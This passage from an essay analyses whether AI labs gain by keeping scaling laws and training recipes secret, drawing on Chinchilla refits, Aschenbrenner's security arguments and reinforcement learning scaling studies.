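The effect is large at realistic levels of use. Suppose a lab wants a model as good as Chinchilla and expects to spend as much compute on running it as on training it, which means processing three times as many tokens in use as in training (T = 3D). The refit then gives 33 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens, or 127 tokens per parameter. Training takes 39 per cent more compute than under the 2022 rule, but the total compute for training and running the model is about a third lower.

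Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's published constants and got smaller savings in their examples. If a lab wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, it saves 17 per cent by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28 per cent. The method requires a lab to predict demand before it starts training. It also assumes that equally good models attract equal demand, although a smaller one responds faster and may attract more.

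The same team trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to check that small models keep improving with so much text. The loss of the smallest was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others, tested up to 1,000, showed no sign of levelling off. The improvement was slower than a formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter would predict, so calculations of this kind overestimate the benefit of very long training.

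Labs now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, enough for a 750-billion-parameter model under the 2022 rule. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to their technical report, or over 1,000 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version.

A lab with a secret scaling law would have lost some of its advantage even if nobody had leaked or rediscovered the law. A rival that wanted a model that was cheap to run would have made it smaller and trained it for longer, and so would have got much of the gain without knowing the law. It would also have seen the small model do better than the 2020 rule predicted. Commercial pressure to cut running costs grew quickly after late 2022, when chatbots attracted large numbers of users, so the secret would probably have lost much of its value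 within a year or two of that.

Mixture-of-experts models also made the rule less useful. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total size no longer determines the compute per token. A lab has to choose the total number of parameters, the number active at once, the number of experts and the amount of text. "Twenty tokens per parameter" does not determine those choices, or even specify which parameters to count. Gundlach and colleagues mention rules for scaling the number of experts among the improvements made since 2023. By then, a lab that had kept the 2022 rule secret would have needed new experiments, as would every other lab.

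### How much a lab could protect by guarding its methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for secrecy in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) each year. Over several years this compounds to a factor of 10 to 100, an advantage he thinks American labs could keep over Chinese competitors if they protected their methods. He points out that the United States accepts large costs to its chip industry for export controls that perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs, while its AI labs let equally valuable methods leak.

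By that measure, a secret worth a factor of 2 to 4 would have been about as valuable as the export controls or a year of ordinary progress in methods. Aschenbrenner lists the Chinchilla scaling laws among the ideas that labs had already published, and says this openness is why many companies and open-source developers have fairly good models.

If threefold gains multiplied perfectly, a lab would need just over four such secrets to reach a factor of 100. But the gains overlap, and with as much overlap as Gundlach and colleagues measured, it would need about six. The argument that small secrets add up still holds, but it requires more secrets, each of which could leak. It also has to allow for the finding by Mertens and colleagues that differences in compute account for most of the performance of the very best models.

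Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better methods than small ones, since the 2022 rule and the switch to transformers both help more at larger budgets. A lab about to spend a hundred times more on training therefore has a reason to guard a method whose gain looks modest today, though its rivals also have more reason to look for the method as the gain grows.

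In 2025, while asking for government help against industrial espionage, Amodei said there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. He gave no examples, and his company has an interest in such help, but the figure is credible. A method with a gain of 2 saves $100 million on a run that would otherwise cost $200 million. If the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would have reached $200 million around the beginning of 2025. The 2022 rule is even shorter than a few lines of code and would have had a comparable value if it had stayed secret until runs cost that much.

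In the same interview Amodei said that the cost of producing a given level of model quality falls about fourfold a year. A twofold gain therefore equals about six months of progress in methods. The holder of the secret also benefits from general progress, so that progress doesn't cancel its advantage, but a lab can't rely on one secret for long.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead matters for safety, because one or two years would give the leading country time to make very powerful AI safe, while one or two months would force it to race. A secret scaling law would have given a lead of 6 to 12 months, which is between the two. A lab might not use that time for caution, because a company can also use a lead to win customers.

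Aschenbrenner's historical example is unusually close to the scaling law case. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it could work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published result to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. In both cases, one side held a correction that the other needed and had no reason to look for. But this is a single case in which secrecy succeeded, in wartime, against one main rival that could not hire Fermi's colleagues. A lab in 2022 had perhaps ten rivals, all recruiting from the same small group of people.

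### Whether the secret would have held

The simplest objection to guarding the 2022 rule is that a rival could have found it by testing the old one, for well under 1 per cent of the cost of Chinchilla. Amodei's account of the first scaling laws fits this objection, since he says researchers measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, which is within the budget of an academic experiment.

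A small experiment helps only if someone has a reason to run it and runs it properly. OpenAI's faulty settings gave the wrong answer even though the fitted curve matched the data almost perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues argue that methods whose gains grow with scale can look unimpressive in small runs, so researchers may overlook them until they have used a great deal of compute. They also suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. The 2022 rule's gain was close to nothing at the budgets OpenAI tested in 2020, but a well-designed set of small runs could still have shown that OpenAI had the wrong rate for how model size should grow with compute.

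The second objection is that people change jobs. Aschenbrenner replies that quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets despite this. People have told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their firm's advantage. He also thinks that only dozens of people need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them.

Aschenbrenner's reply is weaker for the scaling law than for most methods. He says dozens of people need the implementation details and accepts that more would know the basic idea, which for the 2022 rule is the whole secret. He also describes labs in 2024 as nothing like trading firms, since thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and researchers discussed them at parties. Trading firms show that a company organized for secrecy can keep a short secret, but DeepMind in 2022 was set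 up to publish.

### What secrecy costs the lab that keeps it

A lab can choose not to publish a result or disclose its models' sizes, and lose little except some recognition for its researchers, who may care about that a great deal. Preventing leaks by its own staff has much greater drawbacks, because the lab has to restrict who knows what, which makes it harder for researchers to build on or check one another's work.

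Situational Awareness argues that security restrictions would be worth it for the country even if they slowed a lab's research by 10 per cent. A single lab that accepted them would fall behind less careful competitors, but if every American lab did so, the United States would keep 90 per cent of its progress to itself instead of sharing all of it. Aschenbrenner adds that tightening security gradually now would do less damage than tightening it suddenly later.

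His own figure for progress, half an order of magnitude a year, gives a rough idea of how far the restrictions would set back one lab. At that rate, a 10 per cent slowdown loses 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.12 in compute. A twofold gain is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the restrictions could last six years before they cancelled it out. If they halved the speed of research instead, they would cancel it out in about 14 months. Nobody has measured the real slowdown, and the calculation assumes that the restrictions work. Unless they kept the rule secret for longer than simply not publishing it would, the lab would slow its research for no benefit.

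Keeping the 2022 rule unpublished would probably have been worthwhile for a purely commercial lab. Strict internal controls probably would not have been, because too many of the staff would have needed the two numbers that reveal the rule. Such controls make more sense for a lab with many secrets, since the same measures protect them all.

Secrecy also removes outside criticism. Besiroglu and colleagues could find the mistakes in DeepMind's loss formula only because DeepMind had published it. If the formula had been kept secret, the mistakes would have lasted until someone inside the lab noticed them, and the lab would have trained its next model too small if it had relied on the formula.

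### What researchers and governments lose

Most of what outsiders know about the errors of 2020 comes from university teams and independent researchers who worked from published papers. If labs keep scaling results private, such teams have to pay for the original experiments themselves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. They write that without a reliable way to identify promising methods in advance, progress depends on large experiments, which "sidelines most of the academic community".

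If labs kept scaling rules secret, a government would lose a way to judge what they can do. Officials can estimate how many chips a company has, but they need a scaling rule to estimate capabilities from that. If they had used the 2020 rule while one lab secretly had the 2022 rule, they would have underestimated that lab's models by the equivalent of a factor of 2 to 5 in compute at Chinchilla's budget. The error would have mattered for any regulation that relied on training compute. Cottier and colleagues worry more generally that rising costs concentrate AI development in a few companies with little public oversight, though they note that fewer developers may also find it easier to cooperate on safety.

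Supporters of secrecy can reply that a lab could brief its government confidentially. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects the government to help protect the secrets, because he doubts that a private company could resist a determined foreign intelligence service. A briefing would solve the government's problem if the lab told the truth and officials had the expertise to understand it, but it wouldn't help universities or smaller companies. Supporters of secrecy can also object that publication gives the method to every competitor and foreign government at once, including those that export controls are meant to slow down.

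### Reinforcement learning as a harder case

Research on scaling up reinforcement learning is a better test of whether scaling knowledge is worth guarding than the 2022 rule, which was cheap to check. A study by Khatri and colleagues, carried out at Meta with researchers from several universities, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. By comparison, a sweep capped at 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to expose the error in the 2020 rule, would take an estimated 1,000 to 3,300 hours on the older H100. At $3 an hour, the price assumed for an H100 in 2026, the Meta study would have cost more than $1.2 million, and GB200 chips are more expensive than H100s.

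The research also used a lot of compute relative to the training it informs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with about 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. Meta's researchers used several times as many chip-hours, on faster chips, to study the method.

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate on mathematics problems it hadn't trained on:

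R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible improvement, and B determines how steeply it improves. The team first compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. It then combined the best choices into one recipe and removed each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Finally, it trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

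Two of the findings would have made this a valuable secret. First, some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so a rival with a small budget could easily have picked the wrong one. Second, some choices changed the ceiling A, not just the speed of improvement. For example, calculating the last layer's output with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. On the fitted curve, a rival without this fix could not get above 0.52 with any amount of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore infinite for any target above 0.52, and the formula for converting a gain into months no longer applies.

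Even so, the Meta team published the whole recipe, and the Chinese company MiniMax had already described the precision fix. Khatri and colleagues write that they combined existing methods and did not invent new ones, so their 400,000 hours went into learning which published methods keep working at scale. Secrecy would also have been awkward to arrange, because five of the study's nine authors did the work at Meta but list a university or another company as their institution.

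Others have since published related work with less compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours for its experiments, of which IsoFLOP sweeps and the runs to check them took only about 5,000. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), on how to divide compute in reinforcement learning, relied partly on a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University. These papers show that university-scale compute can still produce scaling results in a field where the first large study needed a lot of it. But neither repeats the Meta study, so they don't show that a rival could have found the same recipe with a seventh of the compute.

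Such knowledge may still have value as a secret, even though one company published it. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and it may well have had a comparable recipe before Meta's team published theirs in October 2025. If so, OpenAI kept its recipe private but lost exclusive use of it when Meta published. A lab can't stop another lab from paying for the same experiments and publishing the results, even if it controls its own staff and papers.
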